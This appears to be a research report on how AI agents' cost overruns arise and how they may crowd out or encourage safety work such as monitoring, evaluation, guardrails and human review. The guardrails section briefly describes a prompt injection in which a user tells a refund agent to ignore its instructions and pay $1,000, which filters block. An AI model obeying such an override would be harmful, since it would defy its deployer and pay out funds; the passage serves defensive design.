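# How Unexpected Deployment Costs Affect Safety Engineering for AI Agents

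## Agents, safety engineering and cost surprises

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents in customer service, programming, finance and office administration, and many have found them far more expensive to run than planned. Safety engineering is the work of preventing, detecting and limiting the harm that agents do. It also costs money, so a company whose agents have gone over budget has a reason to cut spending on safety engineering. But the company also has a reason to use its agents less, or for narrower jobs, which may make them safer. It is unclear which effect is larger, and there is little direct evidence on either.

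Suppose an online retailer replaces its website chatbot with an agent that can look up orders, change delivery addresses and pay refunds. Its managers forecast 100,000 conversations a month at 60 cents each, or $60,000. The number of conversations matches the forecast, but each one costs $1.20, so the bill is $120,000. The extra $60,000 is the cost surprise. The $1.20 figure comes from *Unlocking agentic value*, a paper by the accounting and consulting firm EY, in which a service chat that once cost $0.04 costs $1.20 when it involves retrieval, planning and subagents (further agents that handle parts of the task). In *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, Kelly (2026) reports a survey by the software company Cloudera that suggests the retailer's problem is not rare. In the survey, 89 percent of organizations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans over token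 costs.

The manager in charge must now find $60,000 a month. She can cut the number of runs (a run is one task from start to finish, here one conversation), perhaps by sending simple questions back to the old chatbot. She can switch to a cheaper, weaker model. She can keep and inspect fewer records of what the agent does, test it less before each change, or require staff approval for fewer of its refunds. Or she can leave the agent alone and take the money from another project, such as a new warehouse system. Savings on wages may not cover the gap. CX Today's *What Do Rising Compute Costs Mean for CX Leaders?* reports that only 20 percent of customer-service leaders in an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner had reduced their staff because of AI.

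An agent's running costs are harder to justify in customer service, because the labor it replaces is cheap. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems, conducted between April and November 2025. Teams whose agents assisted medical professionals or senior engineers said that running costs were negligible compared with those people's pay. A retailer using agents for customer service doesn't have that advantage. Gartner (2026) expects AI to cost more than $3 per resolved customer query by 2030, which is more than many offshore human workers cost.

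### What the retailer is paying for

There is no agreed line between an agent and a chatbot, as Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its guidance for companies that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines a program as an agent only if the model controls the course of the work. The retailer's new system meets this definition, but its old chatbot, which took a question and returned an answer, does not. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the new system's model looks up the order, reads the courier's tracking record, decides that a refund is due, calls the payment system and writes a reply. It works in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last, until it has nothing more to do or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

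Every turn of that loop costs money. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and the companies that supply the models usually charge by the token. The cost of running a model is called the inference cost. PYMNTS's *AI Model Training vs Inference* gives the example of a company whose customer-service chatbots may handle thousands of queries an hour. Each query triggers inference, so the charges never end. Under usage-based pricing, the bill depends on the number of tokens, whereas a flat fee per employee would stay the same. An agent that runs the model ten times to settle one complaint therefore costs several times as much as a chatbot that runs it once.

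Integration cost is what the retailer pays to connect the agent to its order database, payment system and procedures, and to keep those connections working when either side changes. Some old software has no interface for other programs, so the agent must use its screens as a person would.

EY divides the cost of an agent into seven categories and observes that most companies include only the first three (tokens, licences and infrastructure) in their business case. The four that tend to appear later are governance, organizational change, failure and recovery, and possible future taxes on agents. Much of safety engineering would fall under governance. Part of the retailer's unexpected cost may therefore be safety work, and a manager who cuts that work may think she is correcting the overrun itself rather than taking money from safety to cover another cost.

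That bill covers several kinds of work. One is monitoring, which means checking what deployed agents do, during the run or afterwards. At the retailer, a program records every tool call and raises an alarm if refunds double within an hour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after it is deployed.

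Evaluation means testing the agent against defined tasks or criteria. The retailer keeps 500 old complaints with known correct answers and runs the agent on them before each change. It can also grade a sample of live conversations, which overlaps with monitoring. OpenAI recommends setting up evaluations before replacing a large model with a smaller one, to see where the smaller one fails. Some of the manager's cuts are therefore worse in combination. If she stops testing in March and switches to a cheaper model in April, she will learn about its mistakes from her customers.

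A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or change what goes into an agent, what comes out, or what it does. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000. Small models and fixed rules check the message first, and the refund tool never runs. Guardrails built on language models also use tokens, so they add to the cost of running the agent and might have to be cut to reduce it.

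Access limits determine what the agent can see, use or change. The retailer's agent can pay refunds of up to $200 and cannot open card details. IMDA advises companies to build such limits into the software rather than rely on written instructions to the model. An access limit costs little to keep once built, so removing it saves almost no money directly. Raising the refund ceiling is still tempting because it leaves fewer cases for paid staff.

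Those staff do the human review, approving actions in advance or checking them later. OpenAI suggests human review for sensitive or irreversible actions such as cancelling orders or authorizing large refunds. It was also the most common method among the 31 survey respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents. Of these, 74 percent relied on people to check outputs, and 52 percent used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The interviewed teams that used judges also had experts check low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

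### Spending, coverage and exposure

A company's safety budget can be a very misleading measure of how careful it is, because safety spending, coverage and exposure can all move in different directions. Coverage is the share of runs that a given check examines. Exposure is the number of runs, weighted by how much harm each could do.

The retailer's refunds show how. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, each of which could lose $100, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Exposure is 10,000 × $100, or $1 million. Reviewers check half of the refunds before payment, at $2 a check, and catch four out of five of the errors they look at. The expected harm is then

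exposure × error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

which comes to $1,000,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or $6,000. In plainer terms, the agent makes 100 errors, the reviewers see 50 and stop 40, and 60 get through at $100 apiece. The table compares three things the manager might do next.

| Situation | Refund runs | Exposure | Review spending | Coverage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
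| Before the cost surprise | 10,000 | $1.0 million | $10,000 | 50% | $6,000 |
| Half the review work goes | 10,000 | $1.0 million | $5,000 | 25% | $8,000 |
| A web form takes over most refunds; staff review the rest | 2,000 | $0.2 million | $4,000 | 100% | $400 |
| The agent takes on more refunds | 30,000 | $3.0 million | $15,000 | 25% | $24,000 |

The safety budget alone doesn't show which choice is safer. The web form, which pays simple refunds by fixed rules, cuts safety spending by 60 percent and expected harm by more than 90 percent, although the form will also make mistakes that the table leaves out. It also saves $9,600 a month in running costs because 8,000 conversations no longer need the agent. In the last row, the retailer spends 50 percent more on safety than it did at the start, but expected harm quadruples because the number of runs has tripled and the reviewers have not kept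 up.

The formula assumes that errors are equally common in checked and unchecked runs. If a judge sends doubtful cases to a person, the same coverage should catch more errors. Coverage also doesn't measure how well each check works. A retailer that replaced reviewers who checked half its refunds with an LLM judge that checked all of them would double its coverage and cut its spending, but it would catch fewer errors if the judge missed two in three.

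Dayos, a business-software firm whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight was before giving requests to an agent. The agent handles about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. Review coverage is low in the first group because the actions are easy to undo. The last group requires no spending on checking the agent because the agent isn't used there, but measuring safety spending per ticket would misleadingly make that group look the most neglected.

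### Two hypotheses

According to the crowding-out hypothesis, a cost surprise leads a firm to do less safety work per run because it needs the money to cover the overrun. "Safety work per run" means how often the firm checks runs of a given kind and how good those checks are. Safety spending can fall without any crowding out, for example if a supplier halves the price of its monitoring software and a retailer keeps monitoring as before.

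Under the careful-deployment hypothesis, a firm that faces a cost surprise reduces its exposure, does more safety work per run, or both. It might give agents fewer permissions, withdraw them from jobs that are no longer profitable, or inspect runs more closely because each one now costs enough to justify the attention.

Both claims compare the firm with how it would have been if the forecast had been right. A before-and-after comparison is not enough while companies are expanding their use of agents. The retailer's exposure might rise by 20 percent in the year after the surprise and still be lower than it would have been without the surprise.

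The second hypothesis is easier to satisfy because either half is enough, and despite its name it requires no care. A firm that cuts runs purely to save money has reduced its exposure if those runs could have done harm. But the expensive runs are not necessarily the dangerous ones. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped token spending at $1,500 a month per employee after using up its AI budget in four months. A long session that summarizes documents counts heavily against such a cap, while a two-line command that deletes a database barely counts. Still, some cost controls do work as safety controls. EY recommends spending ceilings and automatic shutoffs, which will halt a malfunctioning agent whatever the firm's reason for installing them.

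Both hypotheses can be true of the same firm. Suppose the retailer cuts its refund runs from 10,000 to 4,000 and also dismisses every reviewer. Safety work per run falls sharply, as crowding out predicts, and exposure falls by 60 percent, as careful deployment predicts. The agent now makes 40 errors, all of which get through, and expected harm drops from $6,000 to $4,000. If the manager had kept 8,000 runs, expected harm would have risen to $8,000. The break-even point is 6,000 runs. Whether a cost surprise makes a firm's agents more or less dangerous overall therefore depends on the size of both effects, a trade-off that a later section sets out formally.

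The firms discussed here are those that deploy agents, like the retailer, and those that sell them, including model developers that sell finished agents. One company may do both. Whichever firm pays for the tokens bears the unexpected cost. A vendor that charges the retailer a fixed price per resolved complaint pays for the extra inference itself, and if it saves money by monitoring less, the retailer may never find out. IMDA warns deployers that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control.

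People outside these firms have a stake in the answer because they would bear much of the harm. A mistaken refund costs the retailer $100. If the agent gives a customer's home address to a stranger, the customer bears most of the damage, and the retailer loses only what a court or regulator orders it to pay and whatever business it loses. Many agents are already in a position to cause such harm. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 40 percent of deployed agents mainly served external customers and 69 percent retrieved confidential data. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that developers and deployers have little incentive to worry about harm to people, and that organizations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements of what firms did after an unexpectedly high bill, but they suggest that the checks most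 at risk are those that a firm pays for and that mainly protect someone else.

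## Why agent bills exceed forecasts

The retailer forecast the number of conversations correctly, but each one cost $1.20 instead of the 60 cents it expected. Errors of this size are easy to make because an agent's token use can grow much faster than the length of its task.

### How a run uses tokens

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. After the retailer's agent looks up an order, the software around the model sends everything again so the model can choose the next step: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message, the order record and whatever the model has written so far. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, and those agents also carried the full history into every round.

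Let b be the number of tokens in the base prompt and k the number that each step adds. The first step reads b tokens, the second b + k, the third b + 2k, and so on. Over n steps the model reads

nb + kn(n − 1)/2

tokens. With b = 5,000 and k = 2,000, ten steps read 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens, and 40 steps read 200,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.76 million. The second run is four times as long and reads more than twelve times as much. A manager who works out a price per step from a pilot with short runs will therefore be badly wrong about long ones.

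Nearly all the tokens agents use are input. The software company JetBrains tracks its engineers' use of coding agents, and Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median call there sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as the model returned.

Caching makes re-reading cheaper because the supplier stores the processed form of text the model has already read and charges much less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The table applies these prices to the example, assuming the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step.

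| Length of run | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 140,000 | 5,000 | $1.32 | $0.41 |
| 40 steps | 1.76 million | 20,000 | $14.88 | $1.80 |
| 200 steps | 40.8 million | 100,000 | $330.40 | $15.30 |

With caching, the 40-step run costs only a little more than four times as much as the 10-step run. But in very long runs, cost again grows much faster than length. A 200-step run is five times as long as the 40-step run and costs 8.5 times as much.

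The table leaves out the charge for storing text in the cache. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges 25 percent more than the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Suppose the retailer's agent stops after 40 steps and waits until the next morning for someone to approve a refund. By then the cache has expired, and the model must read about 85,000 tokens at full price, which costs 68 cents instead of about 2 cents. Human approval can therefore add to the inference bill as well as the wage bill.

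Which tokens cost the most depends on the supplier's price list. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of the work. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 and found that output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51 percent of the cost. Shortening prompts might therefore save some firms much more than others.

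Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on 404 software bugs. Depending on the agent, a failed repair cost between 1.26 and 5.42 times as much as a successful one, because the agents kept trying before they gave up. If a failure costs twice as much as a success, and the retailer's agent succeeds 95 percent of the time in a pilot but 80 percent of the time with real customers, the cost per solved case rises by 36 percent, even at the same token price.

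Subagents can raise or lower the bill. In the example, four subagents taking ten steps each read a total of 560,000 tokens, less than a third of what one agent reads in 40 steps, because each carries a shorter history. But coordination adds costs. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a review of research on agent costs, Liu and Li (2026) include the extra model calls, the shared background that several agents read and the messages between them. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so one request can start a very large number of runs.

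### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Token prices have fallen quickly. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. But firms don't stay at a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

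A bill is the price per token times the tokens per run times the number of runs. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what US businesses paid. The average price of a million tokens fell by 41 percent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Suppose that over the same months the retailer gives its agent harder complaints, and the typical run grows from 10 steps to 20. The agent then reads 480,000 tokens per run instead of 140,000, and the bill for reading doubles despite the lower price.

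The same text also produces roughly 30 percent more tokens on recent Claude models than on those older than Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. A firm that upgrades from one of the older models and keeps its old estimate will therefore use about 30 percent more tokens than it forecast. Liu and Li note that the rework caused by moving to a weaker model can cost more than the cheaper calls save.

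Still, bills don't have to rise. Ramp's price fell partly because suppliers cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. In August, the top 1 percent of spenders reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent.

### The same task at thirty times the price

McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* warns that token use can vary by up to 30 times when an agent performs the same task. The figure appears to come from Bai and colleagues, who report it as a maximum. On average, the most expensive of their four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal repeated each task 15 times in every setting and found that costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around the mean. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that spread would make the most expensive of four runs about 1.8 times as costly as the cheapest, so the two experiments roughly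 agree.

Even very wide variation in cost between conversations wouldn't explain the retailer's bill, because chance differences average out over many runs. If the cost of a single conversation had a standard deviation as large as its mean, the total for 100,000 independent conversations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percent of its mean. Random variation matters more to a firm that runs a few dozen very long jobs a month. It also matters when many runs go wrong together, such as when a broken payment connection makes thousands of them retry at once.

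If the bill doubles, the average conversation cost twice the forecast, most likely because the pilot used different tasks from the ones customers bring. Across the 500 problems that Bai and colleagues used, the gap between the highest and lowest token use was about 7 million tokens. Human estimates of how long a problem would take a programmer were a poor guide to its token use. Of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low.

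The wording of a request also affects the bill. When Smékal replaced a full task description with a short account of what the user wanted, spending rose by 30 percent on average and by 115 percent on one task. A pilot that uses test messages carefully written by staff will not show this increase.

A trial run can make a cost forecast much more accurate. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the costs of other tasks, the typical error was 161 percent. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36 percent, though he still had to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover 90 percent of settings. He tested five coding tasks and one model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to customer service, but a retailer could easily afford to try its agent on a few hundred real complaints before setting a budget.

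Costs are harder to forecast when employees can start agents at will. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as the engineer at the 10th. A new model that arrived in the fourth week accounted for 45 percent of all token spending within two weeks. The heaviest users stayed largely the same, so each person's use last month would predict next month's use better than headcount would. Morley (2026) argues in *Who sets the AI budget?* that the budgeting process itself is a problem, because engineers won't submit a request for ten or a hundred times as much AI work and finance departments can't tell which part of current spending is waste.

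### From flat fees to usage-based pricing

For some firms, the unexpected costs of 2026 came from a change in pricing. GitHub's Copilot began as a programming assistant and grew into an agent that can work on its own for hours. Until June 1, a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising inference cost and could no longer do so. It kept the monthly business fee at $19 per user, but the fee now buys $19 of credits that customers use up as they consume tokens.

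Suppose a firm has 100 developers on this plan. Ninety of them use $10 of credits a month and ten use $300, for a total of $3,900. The firm now pays that full amount, when it might have paid $1,900 for the same usage under the old system. GitHub raised the allowance to $30 per user for June, July and August, which would reduce the bill to $2,800 in those months. The full increase would therefore arrive in September, when the firm might not expect it.

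GitHub used to bear much of the cost that surprised the firm. McKinsey calls the old flat fees a "safety net" because they hid what heavy use cost. The new system makes spending easier to control, since managers can set a budget for each user and choose whether work stops when the credits run out. However, GitHub no longer lets users who run out of their allowance continue on a cheaper model. Automated code review, which is a safety check, now uses paid computing minutes as well as credits.

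The cost may move back to suppliers. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work, which would leave suppliers paying for long or failed runs.

### Integration costs

Token charges appear on an invoice, but integration costs are spread across several departments' budgets, and often nobody adds them up. KPMG's *The new tokenomics of AI* (2026) gives the example of the cost of connecting an agent to old software, which firms tend to record under the old software's budget. If the retailer's warehouse department builds an interface so that the agent can read its order database, the cost will look like ordinary database maintenance.

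Data platforms, where firms store and search their records, are a major source of unexpected agent costs. Many charge by the amount of computing and storage used. An employee dealing with a missing parcel might open one record, while an agent might run five searches and repeat them after an error. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Cost Overruns Force Board Escalations and Spending Freezes* that firms surveyed by the cost-management company Mavvrik named data platforms more often than any other source of unexpected AI spending.

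A firm needs more connectors as it buys agents from more vendors. If six vendors' agents each need access to ten internal systems, the firm may have to build and maintain 60 connections. With a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, each vendor and each system needs only one, for a total of 16. But Liu and Li note that using the standard consumes tokens, because the software must insert a description of every tool into the prompt and every result into the history. Twenty tool descriptions of 250 tokens each would double the 5,000-token base prompt in the earlier example and add 200,000 tokens to a 40-step run, so higher inference costs can offset the savings on integration.

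Staff time may be the largest cost. DataRobot's *The Hidden AI Tax* (2025) presents a survey by the research firm IDC. Organizations that used generative AI in more than three quarters of their departments had tools from six vendors on average, and AI work occupied 48 percent of their IT staff, compared with about a third at organizations with limited use. DataRobot blames much of this on managing many separate tools. But it sells a single platform that would replace them, and firms that do more with AI would need more people for it anyway.

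When the supplier releases a new model, the retailer must run its 500 test complaints again, rewrite instructions that produce different results with the new model, and perhaps retrain the staff who review refunds. EY observes that the costs of reorganizing work around an agent often recur with every major upgrade, on the supplier's timetable.

When a firm uses an agent less, its inference costs fall, but its integration costs can stay the same. Suppose two engineers keep the retailer's connections working at $15,000 a month each, which adds 30 cents to each of 100,000 monthly conversations. If the manager halves the number of conversations, the token bill halves too, but the engineers still cost $30,000, or 60 cents a conversation. An inference overrun therefore gives her a good reason to use the agent less, as the careful-deployment hypothesis predicts, but an integration overrun gives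 her a weaker one. An integration overrun also takes up more of her engineers' time, and they may be the same people who maintain the agent's logs, tests and guardrails, so it seems more likely to crowd out safety work. This argument rests on how the costs behave, and the surveys of overruns cannot test it because they mostly report one total for each firm.

### How common overruns are

Most surveyed firms report going over budget, but the surveys measure different things. IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) has the most useful figures, because they cover agents specifically and show the size of the overrun. IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026) adds a regional survey of spending on AI in the cloud.

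| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | 318 senior decision-makers at firms with over 1,000 staff in the US, UK and Ireland, July 2025 | Costs "higher or much higher than expected" | 96% for generative AI, 92% for agents |
| McKinsey | Companies using AI; published July 2026 | "Exceeding their AI budgets" | 93% |
| IDC, worldwide | Enterprises, July 2026 | More than 10% over the agent budget in the past 12 months | 67% |
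| IDC, regional | Organizations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, April 2026 | Any amount over the 2025 cloud AI budget | 61% |

The two highest figures use the loosest definitions of an overrun. McKinsey's 93 percent could include a firm that went over by 1 percent, and DataRobot asked about expectations, which a firm may never have written down. In IDC's worldwide survey, 43.1 percent of firms were over by 10 to 25 percent, 18.5 percent by 26 to 50 percent, and 5.4 percent by more than half. The retailer, whose bill doubled, would be in the last group. If that group averaged 75 percent over and all the remaining firms were exactly on budget, the average overrun would be about 19 percent. For a firm with IDC's average agent bill of $117,558 a month, this would mean roughly $19,000 of unplanned spending each month. In the regional survey, 83 percent of the overruns were under 15 percent.

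The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending, gives no overrun rate for AI budgets in its *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), although the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) credits the foundation's annual report with the finding that 73 percent of organizations had exceeded their AI budgets. Of the report's 1,192 respondents, 98 percent now manage AI spending, up from 31 percent two years earlier, and respondents struggle to see what AI costs and which department should pay.

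These organizations can benefit from alarming numbers. McKinsey sells advice, DataRobot sells software that it says controls costs, and IDC sells research and uses its survey to promote its guides to agent spending. Without inventing anything, a sponsor can choose a question without a threshold, survey people who already worry about AI costs, and put the largest percentage in the headline. Respondents also answer from memory, and their budgets may have been guesses. Smith reports that 89 percent of firms in Mavvrik's survey missed their AI forecasts by more than 10 percent, but that figure could include firms that spent less than they forecast.

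A low overrun rate doesn't necessarily mean that costs are well controlled. DoiT, which sells cloud-cost services, cautions that overruns are also less common where projects are smaller and tracking is less systematic. IDC presents the small overruns in its regional survey as evidence that early governance works, but small projects might also explain them.

The surveys are more useful for comparing answers within one sample than for their headline rates. IDC found that 61.8 percent of firms gave their own cost governance one of its more mature ratings, while only 45.4 percent had live dashboards of token use and cost for each workflow. A sample skewed toward firms worried about costs would not easily explain that gap, which suggests that firms overrate their own controls. Surveys with different sponsors and questions also consistently find that overruns are common, though they don't establish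 that nine firms in ten face a serious one. Going over budget also doesn't necessarily mean spending more than the firm once expected. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* notes that 35 percent of respondents in 2025 thought their AI spending would reach $10 million within a year, but only 23 percent of those asked in 2026 reported spending that much.

### One-off surprises and lasting increases

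Some of the retailer's extra $60,000 may not recur. A faulty tool that caused endless retries stops costing money once an engineer repairs it, and the retailer only has to clean up its old order records once. Longer runs, usage-based pricing and the upkeep of connections will cost money every month. Model upgrades also recur, although they are easy to mistake for one-time costs. If the supplier releases two major models a year, the retailer should budget for two rounds of rework.

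The difference between one-time and lasting costs matters for safety because most safety work is continuous. Suppose the retailer pays $120,000 once to reconnect its payment system. If the manager covers this by dismissing her reviewers, who together cost $10,000 a month, she needs a year to recover the money and then has no reviewers. It would be better to pay from a reserve or postpone another project. A lasting increase of $60,000 a month comes to $720,000 a year, which a reserve can't cover for long, so she has to redesign the agent, narrow its job, charge more or withdraw it.

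She may have to act before she knows which kind of increase she faces. Harness's *State of AI in FinOps 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, found that most teams could not trace the source of a cost spike within a day and that nearly a third needed a full week. According to IDC, engineers often see the problem at once but have no authority over the budget, while the finance department, which does, may learn of it only from an invoice weeks later. Splitting the bill into price per token, tokens per run and number of runs would help her tell the difference. If only the tokens per run have jumped, and they jumped on the day a tool changed, the increase is probably temporary.

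Even a lasting increase in token use can cost less over time if prices fall. If the whole $1.20 were token charges and the retailer's price fell by 41 percent, as Ramp's average did between March and September, the same conversation would cost 71 cents. By autumn, the lower price would have mostly closed the gap that led a manager to dismiss her reviewers in March. But she couldn't have relied on this. Part of Ramp's decline came from firms choosing weaker models, and EY warns that suppliers may still be selling some computing below cost. Bain's *FinOps for AI* projects that a typical consumer-goods company with $10 billion in revenue will see its annual technology running costs rise from about $250 million to $450 million by 2035, even if it manages that spending well.

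## Cost overruns and testing in earlier software projects

Companies have run over budget on software for decades. Researchers have measured how large the overruns get and, separately, what happens to testing when a project runs short of time or money. None of these studies involved agents, but connecting an agent to a firm's systems is a software project, and testing an agent before release is much like testing any other program.

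### A few very large overruns

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares the final cost with the estimate for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times as much because a small number ran far over budget. In the worst case, a job to customize a workflow had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

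The large overruns fit a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly

(x / 2)^−1.3

The 1.3 is the tail exponent, and a lower value means a fatter tail. (The paper writes the equation in a different form, where this exponent appears as 2.3.) Each time x doubles, about 41 percent of the projects above the old value are also above the new one. Under a bell curve, the share of projects above x would shrink much faster, and a project at 20 times its estimate would be practically impossible. The table applies the formula to the whole sample.

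| Final cost | Share of all projects |
|---|---|
| More than 2 times the estimate | 10.6% |
| More than 4 times | 4.3% |
| More than 10 times | 1.3% |
| More than 20 times | 0.5% |

The last row is probably too low, because more projects passed ten times their estimate than the curve predicts.

The first row is easy to misread because the original paper put 26.5 percent of observations in the tail, which sounds like a quarter of all projects. *Author's clarification* (2023), a one-page notice in the same journal, explains that the percentage refers to 495 of the 1,870 projects that went over their estimate. Those 495 are 10.6 percent of all 4,677 projects. The exponent doesn't change, but the chance of a project costing more than double its estimate is about one in ten, not one in four. Sixty percent of projects finished at or below their estimate.

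The public sector looks similar. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied 1,355 government IT projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned. However, 18 percent went over budget by more than 25 percent, and the typical project in that group went over by 130 percent. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors and both drew on US government records.

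IT projects may be riskier than any other kind. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 project types and found that only IT had a tail exponent of 1 or less, which makes the average overrun mathematically infinite. In practice, this means that the average of past projects never settles, because eventually there is an overrun large enough to outweigh the earlier ones. Estimates of the exponent are unstable, though, and the 2022 fit of 1.3 implies a finite average. IT may also not be unique, since Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn had already described the costs of the Olympic Games as having an infinite average.

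In their 2022 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to dependencies between parts of a system. If the retailer's payment supplier changes how it reports refunds, engineers may have to change the refund tool, the fraud alarm, the reviewers' approval screen and half of the test cases. To see whether such dependencies could produce a power law, the researchers simulated a system of 300 components. About half had no links to the others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget, and the same overrun then spread to every component linked to it, and on to the components linked to those. The results fit a power law, but the simulated tail began at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the estimate in the real data. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism empirically. Their explanation is plausible,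 but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

### Why an average reserve fails

Suppose the retailer plans to spend $300,000 connecting its agent to its order and payment systems. The manager reads that the average project costs 1.8 times its estimate, so she sets aside another 80 percent, or $240,000. If her project is like those in the sample, she has a 60 percent chance of not needing any of the reserve and a 10 percent chance of the project costing more than double its estimate, which would exhaust the reserve. Under the fitted curve, projects that cost more than double their estimate cost 8.7 times the estimate on average, which for her would be $2.6 million against a total budget of $540,000.

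A reserve equal to the average overrun is far more than most projects need, but far too small for the bad ones. For a $300,000 project, covering the overrun in 95 cases out of 100 would take a reserve of about $770,000. Covering it in 99 would take about $3.4 million, which a board is very unlikely to set aside for a project of that size.

Pooling risk across many projects, as an insurer does, helps a large company less when overruns have a heavy tail. With a bell curve, the company would need four times as many projects to halve the uncertainty about the average overrun. With a tail exponent of 1.3, it would need about 20 times as many, because a larger portfolio is also likely to contain a larger extreme overrun. With an exponent of 1 or less, pooling wouldn't reduce the uncertainty at all. Published averages vary widely. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and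 Budzier, 2011) reported an average overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 projects, compared with 80 percent in the larger 2022 sample, although some of the difference may be due to the kinds of projects in each sample.

Limiting the loss is safer than trying to save up for it. If the retailer decides in advance to stop work at $600,000 unless the board approves more, the manager knows the most she can lose without asking, whatever the exponent is. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also recommend shorter and more modular projects, because in their sample each additional year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. That advice is less certain, since the 2022 study found no significant difference in overruns between short and long projects.

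### How far to trust the overrun figures

Overrun statistics have a poor reputation, partly because of the Chaos reports, in which the consulting firm Standish Group sorted IT projects into successful, challenged and failed. *Double Whammy* (2013), another paper by Budzier and Flyvbjerg, lists academics' objections that the sample leaned toward failures, that Standish was not open about how it collected its data, and that its categories were biased. Surveys can also understate overruns. One survey of 412 project managers found a typical cost overrun of only 7 percent, but it asked them about their own current or most recent projects, which they had reason to describe favorably.

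The 2022 study used records of estimated and actual costs, which avoids the problem of flattering answers. But only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers asked for data agreed to share it. The researchers argue that these firms probably manage projects better than most, so results across all firms may be worse, which is reasonable but unproven. They also left out cancelled projects, and argue that including them would make the results look worse. That is surely true of value for money, but it is less clear for cost overruns, because a firm that cancels a project halfway may have spent less than its budget.

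A heavy tail can also result merely from combining groups of projects whose costs vary by different amounts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for this by splitting the sample by size, type and source, and the heavy tail appeared each time.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate is the baseline. Suppose the retailer's project is estimated at $200,000 in the first sketch, $300,000 in the business case and $450,000 in a revised budget halfway through, and it ends up costing $450,000. The overrun is 125 percent, 50 percent or zero, depending on the baseline. The 2022 study used the final business case, which is sensible because the firm commits its money at that point. But according to the study, these budgets were negotiated within the organization, so some overruns may reflect a manager's lowering the estimate to win approval rather than an unforeseen cost.

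### Do agents' running costs behave the same way?

The 2022 data aren't direct evidence on this because they leave out operation and maintenance costs. They cover the cost of delivering a system, which corresponds to the retailer's integration project, not its monthly token bill.

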